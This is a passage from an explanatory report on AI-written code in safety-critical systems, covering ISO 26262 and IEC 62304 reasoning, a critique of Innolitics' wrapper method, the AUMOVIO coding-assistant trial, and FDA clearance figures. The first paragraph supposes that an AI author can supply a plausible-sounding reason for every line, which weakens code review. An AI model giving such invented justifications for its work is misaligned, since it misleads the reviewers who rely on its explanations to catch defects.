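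A better argument for Ladkin's side is that equally rigorous development may leave a different amount of risk in AI-written code than in human-written code. A walk-through, for instance, works less well if the author can invent a plausible reason for every line. This matters because ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, relies on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, rather than on measuring a program's error rate. Engineers believe this principle because of decades of experience with human programmers, who make certain kinds of mistakes and can usually explain their decisions.

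Another weakness of Innolitics' proposed method is that engineers write the requirements after the code exists, so the requirements tend to repeat the code's mistakes. In its hypothetical example, cardiologists use a language model to create a program that detects heart failure, and engineers put the program inside a wrapper that checks its inputs and outputs. The wrapper checks outputs only against expected bounds, so it would miss an error like defect B. If the wrapper is part of the same software system, it also isn't external protection, so it can't lower the IEC 62304 class.

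### AI-written code in approved products

There seems to be no public record of an approved car, medical device or industrial safety system that contains safety-critical code written by a language model. The closest documented case is the AUMOVIO assistant. Nine engineers, all volunteers, used it for two weeks on active production projects, but Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record whether any of the generated code ended up in a product. Five of the nine said the code followed the company's rules most of the time, and one said it always did. The engineers used the checking tool slightly more often than the tools that write and edit code, and they also ran it on code written by people.

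Innolitics counts 2,589 software devices that the FDA cleared from 2016 to April 2026, of which 963 contain AI. The precedents it cites show that the FDA accepts new ways of organising and delivering software, but none is a device known to have AI-written code.

Coding agents are now in everyday use, so some approved devices may well contain AI-written code that their manufacturers reviewed and documented like any other, even though there is no public example. Manufacturers rarely publish how they wrote their code, and the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices only occasionally describe the development method.
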